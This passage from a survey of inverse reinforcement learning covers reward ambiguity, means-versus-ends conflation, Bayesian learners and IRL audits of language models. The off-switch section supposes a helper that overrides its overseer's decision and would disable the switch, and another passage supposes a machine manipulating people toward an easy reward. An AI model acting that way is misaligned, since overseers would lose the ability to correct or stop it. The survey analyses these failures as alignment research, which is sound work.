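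These results assume unlimited data and causal relations without feedback. They also assume that the system always maximizes expected utility, so they may not hold for a system trained never to take a harmful action, whatever the benefit. The bounds allow for every model that fits the data, even far-fetched ones.

### Fairness and harm according to the system's model

Someone may also want to know whether a system's decisions are unfair according to its own model of the world. By one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have had the same expected utility had that person belonged to another group, such as the other sex. Suppose a decision gives the members of one group an average utility of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system's model may predict any average from 0 to 1 for the same people in the other group, so the difference from 0.7 can be anything from −0.7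 to 0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always includes 0 and always has a width of 1. The learner can therefore never conclude that the decision is unfair under the system's model, or that it is even close to fair.

The learner can infer more about harm from behaviour. A decision harms a person who would have done better under some default decision, and the learner knows how often each decision succeeds overall. If 60% of patients do well under the default and 30% do well under the system's choice, a grounded system's model must imply that the choice harms between 30% and 60% of patients.

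These figures come from the standard bounds for two events whose overlap is unknown. Bellot and colleagues print a different formula, which cannot be right for harm as they define it. If both decisions succeeded with 90% of patients, their formula would put the harm at 80% or more, although each decision fails with only 10%. Their conclusion that behaviour partly determines a system's beliefs about harm still holds with the standard bounds.

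### What counts as an action

Every method so far starts from a record of states and actions, but a camera in the office records only images. Michael Cohen raised this problem in *IRL in General Environments*, a 2019 post that introduces a short paper. IRL researchers often do not specify how a machine would turn raw observations into a record of human actions, or know which actions were available. Typical algorithms also assume a finite number of states, with the next state depending only on the current state and action. A machine that learns human goals would have to work without these simplifications, and Cohen uses one of the simplest proposals for such a machine to argue that extending IRL in this way is not trivial. In the comments, Cohen added that people presenting ideas about IRL do not seem to mention that the difficulty of recognising actions might jeopardise the whole approach.

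The way a learner divides behaviour into actions affects the reward it infers. In B, the woman stays with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2. A learner that recognises these two actions infers that staying is worth log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 more to her than going. Suppose instead that a learner working from video distinguishes ten ways of staying, such as leaning back or crossing her legs, each with probability 0.08. Because log(0.08 / 0.2) = −0.92, this learner infers from the same footage that each way of staying is worth 0.92 less to her than going, and concludes that she would rather go than stay in any of the ten ways.

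The learner also has to decide where the teacher ends and the environment begins. If the woman trips and lands in room B, the fall is evidence about her wishes or her planning only if the learner counts it as an action rather than an accident. If her body belongs to the environment, as in Russell's statement of the problem, her actions are the signals she sends to her muscles, which no camera in the office records.

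In the discussion under Cohen's post, one commenter suggested that a learner with inhuman concepts would generalise in inhuman ways, so demonstrations might not teach it what people intend. Cohen defended studying idealised Bayesian learners, arguing that any competent machine must have a fairly accurate world model and so will probably share their failures. Another participant replied that it is wrong to divide an agent into goals, a world model and planning. If that is right, there may be no correct way to separate a teacher's wishes from her beliefs.

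Even a complete list of the physically possible actions may mislead the learner. Suppose room A has a second door, hidden behind a cupboard, that leads to a terrace. The woman does not know about the door, so she never uses it in 1,000 choices. A softmax learner that counts it among her options infers that using it is worth at least about 6 less to her than what she usually does. A helper relying on this inference would keep her away from a terrace she might love. Avoiding this mistake would require knowing which actions she believes she can take.

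## Telling instrumental subgoals from final goals

The woman in the office may go to room B only because she expects a phone call there. Being in room B is then an *instrumental subgoal*, something she wants as a means. The call is closer to a *final goal*, something she wants for itself. A learner that watches her will find the subgoal long before the final goal, because it sees her go to B every day, while the call may come once or never. Different goals also often require the same means. People who want different things all earn money, so watching them earn it reveals little about what they want it for.

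Choices depend on later rewards as well as immediate ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she is thinking of her health.

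### Settling for subgoals

In 2015 Christiano argued that machines might accomplish a lot by learning subgoals. He contrasted ambitious value learning with narrow value learning, in which a machine learns what people are trying to do and which instrumental values guide them. An ambitious learner has to answer questions that people are unsure about or answer inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and then extend the answers to technologies that do not exist yet. A narrow learner can leave these questions open. Where someone's preferences are inconsistent, it only has to do as well as that person would, with any changes the person would reliably recognise as improvements.

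Christiano concedes that this may not be enough in the long run, when machines can plan much better than people. But he points out that people have some clear and lasting subgoals, such as keeping control of the AI systems they use, acquiring resources and working out what they want. A machine could pursue these as well as it can and let its owner decide later what the resources are for. It could also help people deliberate without knowing what they will conclude, because it can recognise many reasoning errors without knowing the final goal.

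*What is narrow value learning?* uses the term more broadly, for any method that produces the behaviour people want within some domain, even if the machine never infers a preference. Under this definition, simple imitation counts as narrow value learning, and so does nearly all existing work on IRL.

The main objection to relying on subgoals is that they can stop serving a person's final goals when circumstances change. People would stop wanting dollars if dollars no longer bought anything. A machine that has learned only that its owner wants dollars might sell everything else the owner has for dollars just as the currency collapses. By default it can't detect the problem, and the owner can give it new data only after seeing the collapse coming. A machine that is uncertain about its owner's goals could keep the owner's options open until it can ask. But which options are worth keeping depends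 on what the owner will want to do with them, so even a machine designed to learn only subgoals needs a rough model of the final goals behind them.

### When a machine is paid for the means

Marklund and colleagues show how much harm a machine can do if it treats a means as even slightly desirable in itself. Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the *common* state, moving leads to the *instrumental* state with a small probability ε and otherwise has no effect. Moving from the instrumental state leads to the *final* state, and from there the machine always returns to the common state. Staying in the common or instrumental state keeps the machine there. To the person the machine works for, each step is worth 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state, and a large number M in the final state. The machine should maximise the average reward per step.

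Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. In each cycle, a machine that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, the best possible average. Now suppose the machine has learned the right rewards for the common and final states but gives the instrumental state a reward of 5. Under these learned rewards, cycling through the states scores 105/102 = 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state scores 5. The machine therefore stays there forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. The same happens if the learned reward for the instrumental state is anything above 0.99.

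Such a mistake arises naturally if the learner confuses reward with value. In this setting, the value V of a state is the total by which future rewards are expected to exceed the long-run average, if the machine acts optimally. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

for some β above 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation. The table sets V to 0 in the common state, since adding a constant changes nothing.

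| State | True reward r | Value V | Learned reward, β = 0.06 | Learned reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.06 | 4.88 | 97.06 |
| Final | 100 | 99.03 | 99.94 | 99.03 |

The instrumental state is almost as valuable as the final one because it is only one step away. Mixing in 6% of the value is therefore enough to turn a reward of −1 into one of nearly 5. The machine gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.02. If ε is small and M is large, this threshold is close to ε + 1/M, so it shrinks towards zero as the final state becomes rarer and more rewarding. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that is best for the learned reward earns a true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

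Potential shaping doesn't do this damage, because a machine gains nothing from it by staying in the same state. When a reward function conflates a subgoal with a final goal, the machine collects the reward again at every step it stays at the subgoal.

The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and an agent can linger in states that are valuable but unrewarding. They cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

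Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually extend the time. A machine that has learned to value these short exercises for their own sake may repeat them forever, since a cured patient would stop coming. Someone who noticed this fault could correct it, but the machine might then learn to value another subgoal. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to fit their formula exactly.

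### How the confusion gets into a learned reward

Marklund and colleagues' other two theorems concern a learner that asks people to choose between short trajectories instead of watching them act. Given two possible steps from the same state, someone who thinks ahead prefers the one that leads to the more valuable state. But the standard method for learning from such choices assumes that people consider only the rewards within the trajectories shown. Theorem 2 states that with unlimited data, and comparisons that connect all the states, the reward this learner infers equals V plus a constant, which is complete conflation, as in the last column of the table. By Theorem 3, a machine that maximises this reward in the three-state example stays in the instrumental state if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. Longer trajectories would give a mixture of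 reward and value.

A better model of how people choose can keep the learner from mistaking a subgoal for a final goal. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) assume that people judge a trajectory by its rewards plus the value they expect to follow from its last state. The learner fits the reward and this expected value as two separate functions. If a chess player nearly always prefers positions in which the opponent has lost the queen, the learner can attribute this preference to the expected value of those positions and still infer that the player cares only about winning.

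The person's expectations do not have to be correct. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right. The learner then assigns the left edge a high expected value but no reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward function and an expected-value function together fit all of a person's preferences between trajectories, the reward function ranks possible futures correctly. They assume that some reward function represents what the person wants and that the person imagines every trajectory continuing in the same way.

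To tell instrumental subgoals from final goals, the learner needs suitable comparisons. Two single steps from the same state share that state's reward, so a choice between them depends only on the expected values of the next states. If two trajectories end in the same state, their expected future value is the same and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. A passive learner sometimes sees this second kind of comparison when someone usually takes one of two equally long routes to the same place.

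### An observer who models planning

An IRL learner with a correct model of planning would not make the mistake in Theorem 2. It can work out that a teacher who gained 5 per step in the instrumental state would stay there, so if it sees the teacher move on every time, it can reject that reward. If it knows that the other two states are worth 0 and 100, it can infer from an optimal teacher's behaviour that the instrumental state's reward is between −100 and 0.99. If the teacher made softmax errors of known strength, the learner could infer all three rewards up to a constant, because the rewards depend only on the state.

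Even when the teacher is optimal, the range of rewards consistent with its behavior can still mislead a helper in a different environment. Suppose the learner estimates the instrumental state's reward as 0.9 when it is actually −1, and the chance of leaving the common state then falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A full cycle now takes 1,002 steps on average and earns only 0.10 per step under the learned reward, so the helper stays in the instrumental state, where it expects 0.9 per step.

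A wrong discount factor also brings conflation back. If the teacher discounts by γ and the learner assumes a smaller factor γ′, the reward

r̂(s, a) = r(s) + (γ − γ′) E[V(s′)]

fits the behaviour perfectly, where V is now ordinary discounted value. The learner counts too little of the future when it plans for the teacher, and the extra term restores exactly what is missing. If γ′ is 0, as in the many IRL methods that treat the teacher as short-sighted, the learner attributes everything the teacher expects to the immediate reward.

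In the three-state example, a small error in the assumed discount factor is enough to mislead a helper. Suppose an optimal teacher discounts by 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.95. Then r̂ includes 4% of the next state's value, and staying in the instrumental state earns about 6.7 per step, compared with 4.9 for cycling. A helper that planned with a factor of 0.95 would still act like the teacher, but one that planned with the teacher's actual factor of 0.99 would stay in the instrumental state.

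In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) designed an algorithm that uses behaviour to learn reward and value separately. It trains a network to distinguish the teacher's steps from an imitator's, and trains the imitator to make its steps harder to distinguish. The network's score for each step consists of a reward term and a shaping term. If the environment has no randomness, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected, the reward term converges to the true reward and the shaping term to the teacher's value function, each up to a constant. If the learned reward may also depend on the action, the reward term can combine reward and value. The learned reward then favours the steps the teacher would have taken, regardless of their purpose.

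Fu and colleagues tested both versions in a maze where the path to the goal went around a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. A new agent trained on the reward that depended only on the state consistently reached the goal, while one trained on the other reward took the old, blocked path. The researchers also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl forwards and scored 130, compared with 315 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for one that kept its old policy. But the restriction can lower performance when the task doesn't change. With a simulated running cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

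### Separating the means from the end

A learner can test whether something is a means to an end by observing the teacher when it no longer leads to that end or is no longer needed for it. The woman in the example goes to B 80% of the time to wait for the call, even though the discomfort of waiting there lowers her log-odds of going by 0.5. If she knows the telephone in B has stopped working, only the discomfort remains, and she goes 38% of the time. The same happens if she can take the call at her desk, because she no longer needs to go to B for it. If she went to B because she liked the room, neither change would affect how often she goes.

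Such a test shows that being in B is a means to the call, but not that the call is a final goal. She wants the call because of the job offer, and may want the job for the salary. To find her final goal, the learner would have to see her in further situations, such as one in which she gets the salary without the job. The theorems about several environments rely on such changes, but they assume that the learner already knows which states and actions could carry a reward.

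*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a formal definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire even if the car were sure to be destroyed without it.

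Under this definition, an agent can intend means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to run the machine, because it would skip either step if someone else had already done it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its utility. They also show that the same condition characterises instrumental goals as previously formalised.

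To tell a subgoal from a final goal, the learner can compare how an agent behaves when different outcomes are guaranteed. For example, a robot that seeks beans only to make coffee will still make coffee if someone hands it beans, but will stop looking for beans if someone hands it coffee.

Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version of the definition, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policies only when it gains by switching. An agent may also have several reasons for a choice, none sufficient alone. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, but would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. The learner then has to find the smallest set of outcomes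 that together explain the choice, and Ward and colleagues consider it infeasible to check every set in practice.

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on the language model GPT-4, instructing it to get a user to say "banana" and telling it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys until the user said the word, then moved on to bananas, as the definition predicts for an instrumental goal. The test can also go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made it recognise what the text was about, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Guaranteeing an outcome shows whether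 the agent intended it only if the guarantee leaves the agent's goals and other beliefs unchanged.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test without changing the stated goal. Their agent, a language model with 20 billion parameters, had to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent picked up the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, so it mostly treated the key as a means to the goal. But the key still had some attraction of its own, because 75% of the agent's wrong moves in the grid without the door were towards the key. In a third grid, the agent could choose between two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, and it picked up the key in 67% of runs. An observer who had seen only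 the grid with the locked door could not have detected this attraction.

### Habit as a third explanation

If the woman keeps going to B after the phone has stopped working, she may like the room, be unaware of the fault, or go out of habit. Psychologists test for habits by making a reward less attractive or by breaking the link between an action and its reward. Much the same changes separate means from ends, but psychologists interpret persistence as a sign of habit, not as evidence that someone values the action itself.

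In rats, long training can make an action persist after its reward has lost its appeal. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, looked for a similar effect in people. In their first experiment, 50 students pressed keys in response to shapes on a screen. At first, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing. Later, pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, but not pressing earned them 90% of the time. The rate of pressing fell from 90% to 38% for a shape the students had seen in 24 training blocks, and from 88% to 36% for one they had seen in six. Extra training made no clear difference, and two further experiments gave no evidence of an effect either.

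On average, these students treated pressing as a means and mostly stopped when it no longer helped. But some continued, and the students differed widely in how they perceived the new odds. An observer who did not know what they believed could have mistaken a failure to notice the change for a habit or a liking for pressing keys. Similarly, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if an experimenter wrongly believes a reward has lost its value, someone who still wants it will keep working for it and appear to act out of habit.

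### Values explained by other values

Instead of a single list of rewards, a learner could infer a structure in which some values explain others. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes this as a way to predict what people want in situations where nobody has watched them. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

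where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself and each impact is the difference that o makes, in the person's view, to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. Suppose that catching the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it 0. She believes that a vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%, and she dislikes the injection by 2. The impact is 15, so being vaccinated is worth 13 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, the impact vanishes and the value falls to −2. A learner that had recorded a reward of 13 for being vaccinated would still take her to the clinic. The formula counts each benefit only once if the outcomes in the sum are direct effects of o that do not affect one another.

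The structure also lets an observer infer what a person would want in situations they have never faced. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the stranger's health, which nearly everyone values. A machine could use the same reasoning to infer that people want to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened.

De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL misses the distinction between instrumental and final goals because it treats a person's overall preferences as rewards. This criticism applies to learners that ignore planning, but the methods Ng and Russell introduced compute a state's value from the rewards that can follow it, so they can represent one state as a means to another. However, these methods usually assume that the person has rational expectations. De Font-Reaulx's formula instead uses the person's actual beliefs, which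 a learner that only watches does not know.

Inferring ends from means also requires more than behaviour. Miriam's vaccination would make just as much sense if she were indifferent to the flu but needed a certificate for work. De Font-Reaulx decides between such explanations using prior knowledge of what people tend to want. He leaves open what a machine should do when a subgoal depends on a false belief, as when someone smokes only because they think it hardly affects their health.

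## How a Bayesian learner handles the remaining uncertainty

When several rewards fit the same behaviour, a learner can give each a probability and revise the probabilities as it watches. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a teacher keeps returning to a state from which it may move by chance to either of two others. The teacher may want to be in any of the three, so they argue that the learner needs a probability distribution rather than a single answer.

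### From prior to posterior

The learner starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each reward function before any observations. It also needs the *likelihood*, the probability that the teacher would act as it did if a given reward were the true one. Ramachandran and Amir assume the kind of softmax-rational teacher that values each action as if it would act perfectly afterwards:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a))

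The number α does the same job as 1/λ. Because the teacher's policy never changes, the learner can multiply the probabilities of the separate acts. Bayes' theorem then gives the *posterior*, the probability of each reward after the observations:

P(R | acts) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁ | s₁, R) · P(a₂ | s₂, R) · …

Suppose the learner in the office considers only three rewards. Under the *mild* reward, the woman gets 0.45 for each step she begins in B and nothing otherwise. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, she chooses the action that leads to B 60% of the time, whichever room she is in. Under the other two rewards, which come from the locked-door example, she chooses it 80% of the time. The *plain* reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. The *deposit* reward adds to this a charge of 9 for entering B and a refund of 10 for leaving.

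| Reward | Probability of choosing B | Prior | After one choice of B | After 100 choices, 80 of them B | After 10,000 choices, 8,000 of them B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.6 | 50% | 43% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Plain | 0.8 | 40% | 46% | 80% | 80% |
| Deposit | 0.8 | 10% | 11% | 20% | 20% |

Each choice of B multiplies the odds against the mild reward by 0.8/0.6, and each choice of A halves them. If she really chooses B 80% of the time, the natural logarithm of the odds grows on average by

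0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) = 0.09

per choice (the unit is the *nat*). After 100 choices, this multiplies the odds by about 9,400. Luck still matters at that point, because the factor is only about 190 if she happens to choose B 76 times and about 480,000 if she chooses it 84 times. A reward that predicts 0.79 is much harder to exclude, and the learner needs about 30,000 choices to reach the same odds against it.

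Each act is as probable under the plain reward as under the deposit reward, so each observation multiplies the probabilities of both rewards by the same number. The odds between them therefore stay at the initial four to one, no matter how many acts the learner observes.

### What the prior still decides

Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. A uniform prior suits a learner that has no information about the reward beforehand, and one concentrated near zero suits environments where most states have little reward or penalty. For adventure games, they use a prior under which similar situations tend to have related rewards. They also prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm, which never mentions a prior, returns the most probable reward under one such prior if the teacher is optimal and the learner has the teacher's whole policy.

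In the two rooms, assuming that rewards depend only on the state leaves one possible reward, up to a constant. This happens only because the assumption gives the plain and deposit rewards a prior probability of zero, which no observation can raise.

Even a prior that rules out no rewards affects the learner's predictions. Suppose the learner treats the woman's four rewards as independent and normally distributed around 0. With unlimited data it knows her policy exactly, and its posterior is its prior restricted to the reward class. It can then predict how often she will try the locked door from A. If each reward has a prior standard deviation of 1, the middle two thirds of its predictions run from 0.52 to 0.81. With the same data but a standard deviation of 10, they run from 0.003 to 0.999.

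### One answer instead of many

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), took a different approach. The learner describes each path by its features, such as the distance driven on motorways, and computes their averages over the observed paths. Many probability distributions over paths have the same averages, and the method chooses the most random of them, the one with the highest entropy. If actions have no random effects, this distribution is

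P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path))

where f(path) is the path's total of each feature and θ is a list of weights. The weights define the reward, and the learner adjusts them until the predicted averages match the observed ones.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method's result as a distribution over reward functions, but its formulas define a distribution over the paths the teacher might take. The method returns a single reward function for the teacher.

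When each action in each room of the office has its own weight, many sets of weights match the woman's behaviour equally well. A program that starts with all weights at zero and improves the fit step by step ends at the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Under this reward, she tries the locked door from A with probability 0.68. This is also the most probable reward under both normal priors above, but a learner that returns only this reward does not show that probabilities of 0.003 and 0.999 may be almost as plausible.

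Estimating the posterior over rewards can take a lot of computation. Ramachandran and Amir sample from it by a random walk through the possible rewards, and must check at each step whether the best policy has changed. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) saves time by first learning a distribution over action values, from which the reward can be computed in one step. Fast approximations can be overconfident. In 100 random grids, the 90% intervals of an older method, AVRIL, contained the true reward in only 52% of states, compared with 90% for the new method.

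### Acting on the average reward

Ramachandran and Amir prove that a helper with a posterior over rewards does best, in expectation, by averaging the rewards over that posterior and following the optimal policy for the average. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on how often and how soon the policy collects each one. This sum is linear in the rewards, so a policy's expected value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

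This rule gives the most influence to the rewards with the largest numbers. Suppose the helper decides for the woman whether to try the locked door from A, and the plain and deposit rewards are equally probable. Trying is worth −0.22 under the plain reward and −9.22 under the deposit reward, an average of −4.72. Staying is worth −1.61 under both, so the helper stays. It also stays under the posterior in the table, which gives the plain reward a probability of 80%, because trying then averages −2.02. The helper stays whenever the probability of the deposit reward is above about 15%. If the deposit were 100 instead of 10, a probability of 1.6% would be enough.

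If the woman would suffer that much, a small chance of it is worth avoiding. But her behaviour fits a deposit of 10 no better than one of 100 or none at all, so the deposit size that determines the decision comes entirely from the prior. Rescaling both rewards to the same range would reverse the decision at even odds, but would also discard the evidence from her mistakes about how strong her preferences are.

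### Guarding against bad cases

A more cautious helper chooses the policy whose worst result, over all rewards it considers plausible, is as good as possible. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, warn that this can make machines useless. A robot might avoid every patch of red floor in case it is lava, and a self-driving car might never merge onto a busy motorway. They propose a compromise that maximises

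w × (average return) + (1 − w) × (average return in the worst cases)

where the averages run over the posterior and the worst cases are a fixed share of it, such as the worst 5%. The second average is called the *conditional value at risk*. With w = 1 the helper follows the mean reward, and with w = 0 it considers only the worst cases. A car that meets an unknown object on the road needs a low w, while a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can afford a high one.

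Choosing by the worst case, unlike choosing by the average, can depend on a constant added to one of the rewards. Adding 10 to every number in the deposit reward does not change what the woman does or prefers. Before the change, the worst result is −9.22 for trying the locked door and −1.61 for staying, so a helper that looks only at the worst case stays. After the change, the worst results are −0.22 and −1.61, both under the plain reward, so the helper tries the door. The helper can avoid this by measuring each policy against a baseline under the same reward, which cancels the constant. Brown and colleagues propose a method that does this, with the teacher's own behaviour as the baseline.

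Bajgar and colleagues measured how much reward a learner loses by being cautious. In each of their 100 grids, the learner saw five demonstrations of five steps each. The results in the table were computed with a slow but accurate sampler. They are scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average over the posterior | Average over the worst 10% of the posterior |
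|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Best for the worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Best for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

The cautious policy scored 4.4 points lower on average but 2.2 points higher in the worst cases, and did about equally well under the true reward. The last row shows how much the learner still had to find out. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the best policy under the true reward crosses other squares that the learner has reason to avoid.

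### When certainty about the policy is enough

The plain and deposit rewards also help settle the exchange between Cohen and Shah about whether a learner that is certain of the policy must also be certain of the utility function. Shah is right that it needn't be while the door is open, because both rewards then have the same best policy. A helper can therefore act with complete confidence even though its posterior will stay at 80 to 20 forever.

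At the locked door, the two rewards favour different actions. Knowing the woman's old policy doesn't tell the helper which one to take, so Cohen's point matters.

Cohen also saw no real difference between being uncertain about a utility function and looking for the one true function, because anyone uncertain between candidates believes one of them is correct. Shah replied that the difference is in how a machine acts while it is uncertain, and cited the off-switch game.

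### The off-switch game

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley described a game in which a machine can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The plan is worth U to the person, who knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over U. Switching off is worth 0. A person who makes no mistakes lets the plan go ahead only if U is positive, so the expected value of waiting is the average of max(U, 0) over the machine's distribution. This is at least as high as the expected value of acting at once or switching itself off.

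Suppose a helper is deciding whether to move the woman's desk into room B. The move is worth 4 to her if she likes the room and −6 if she goes there only for the telephone. The last column shows how often she can make the wrong decision before the helper does better by ignoring her.

| Probability that she likes the room | Moving the desk at once | Waiting for her decision | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
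|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 2.00 | 40% |
| 90% | 3.00 | 3.60 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |

A machine that is uncertain about a person's goals has a reason to defer to that person, but the reason weakens as the machine learns. Once it is 99% confident, deferring to someone who errs one time in fifty is no longer worthwhile.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this reason to wait eventually disappears, a problem he called *fully updated deference*. The machine waits only for the information in the person's decision, so once it has learned everything that people can tell it, it has no reason to wait, even if it is still uncertain. Suppose the helper is 90% sure that the woman likes room B, and it also knows that she will press the switch either way because she hates having her desk moved by a machine (the −6 and 4 already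 include this dislike). Her decision then carries no information. Waiting is worth 0 and moving the desk is worth 3, so the helper moves it, and would disable the switch first if it could. Ramachandran and Amir proved that if no more evidence is coming, the best policy for a posterior is the best policy for its mean, so the machine acts exactly as if it were certain of the mean reward.

People want an off switch mainly in case the machine's model is wrong, and a machine with a wrong model may dismiss their decision to use the switch as a mistake. A defender of the approach can answer that a machine whose prior and model of people are correct would be right, on average, to go ahead despite that decision, but this doesn't address the case where the model is wrong.

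Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, worried that a machine could force people to confirm whichever reward is easiest to satisfy. In the comments, Christiano replied that a Bayesian learner can't expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction if it treats the person's preferences as fixed before it acts. Another commenter gave the example of a machine that thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, and an 80% chance that the person's answer after taking it will be correct. A "yes" would raise the first probability to 73% and a "no" would lower it to 14%, but the average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is still 40%. The machine therefore gains nothing by giving the person heroin to get a "yes". Armstrong objected that a bad model of people can still lead to absurd conclusions. If someone says at gunpoint that they are happy, a learner that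 assumes people are always rational will conclude that they like being threatened.

### Inferring the goals of language models

Researchers have begun to use IRL to find out what language models have learned to pursue. They can test the method by training a model on a known reward and checking whether IRL recovers it, which is impossible with human teachers. They usually train the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts it so that its answers score highly with a separate reward model.

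In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The rewards they inferred distinguished toxic from harmless sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy. For the smaller model, they saved a version of the inferred reward after each of 60 training passes. Eight versions performed about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They consider this variety a strength because users can choose the version that suits them. However, someone who wants to know what the model is pursuing cannot tell from accuracy which version is right.

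Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used Bayesian IRL to make this ambiguity visible. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. For each prompt, they paired a continuation by the trained model with one by the original model. The learner assumed that the reward R is a weighted sum of text features, and that the trained model's continuation wins with probability

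1 / (1 + exp(−α (R(trained) − R(original))))

It started from a normal prior over the weights and processed the pairs in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The inferred reward ranked 75% of pairs correctly for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for the largest. When Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the variance of the reward, which measures the learner's uncertainty, separated the affected texts from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58. They also retrained the original model on the mean inferred reward. With the reward from one round of inference, the model avoided toxic words by producing meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and became about as harmless as a model trained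 on the classifier.

Bou and colleagues conclude from a narrower posterior that their five rounds reduce non-identifiability, but the narrowing does not show that the data have identified the reward. The log determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, a measure of its volume, fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%). With exact calculation, the same pairs give the same posterior whether they are processed in one batch or five, so the difference must come from additional data or from the approximation.

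Their approximation treats all weights as independent, which can understate the uncertainty. If two features always occur together, the learner can infer only the sum of their weights from the data. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the learner observes the sum 100 times, each time with a variance of 1. The true posterior variance of the difference between the weights is still 2, but the approximation gives 0.02. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce the ambiguity by giving more weight to pairs on which the inferred reward is uncertain or wrong. This can help separate rewards that differ on some pair, but not rewards that match on all of them.

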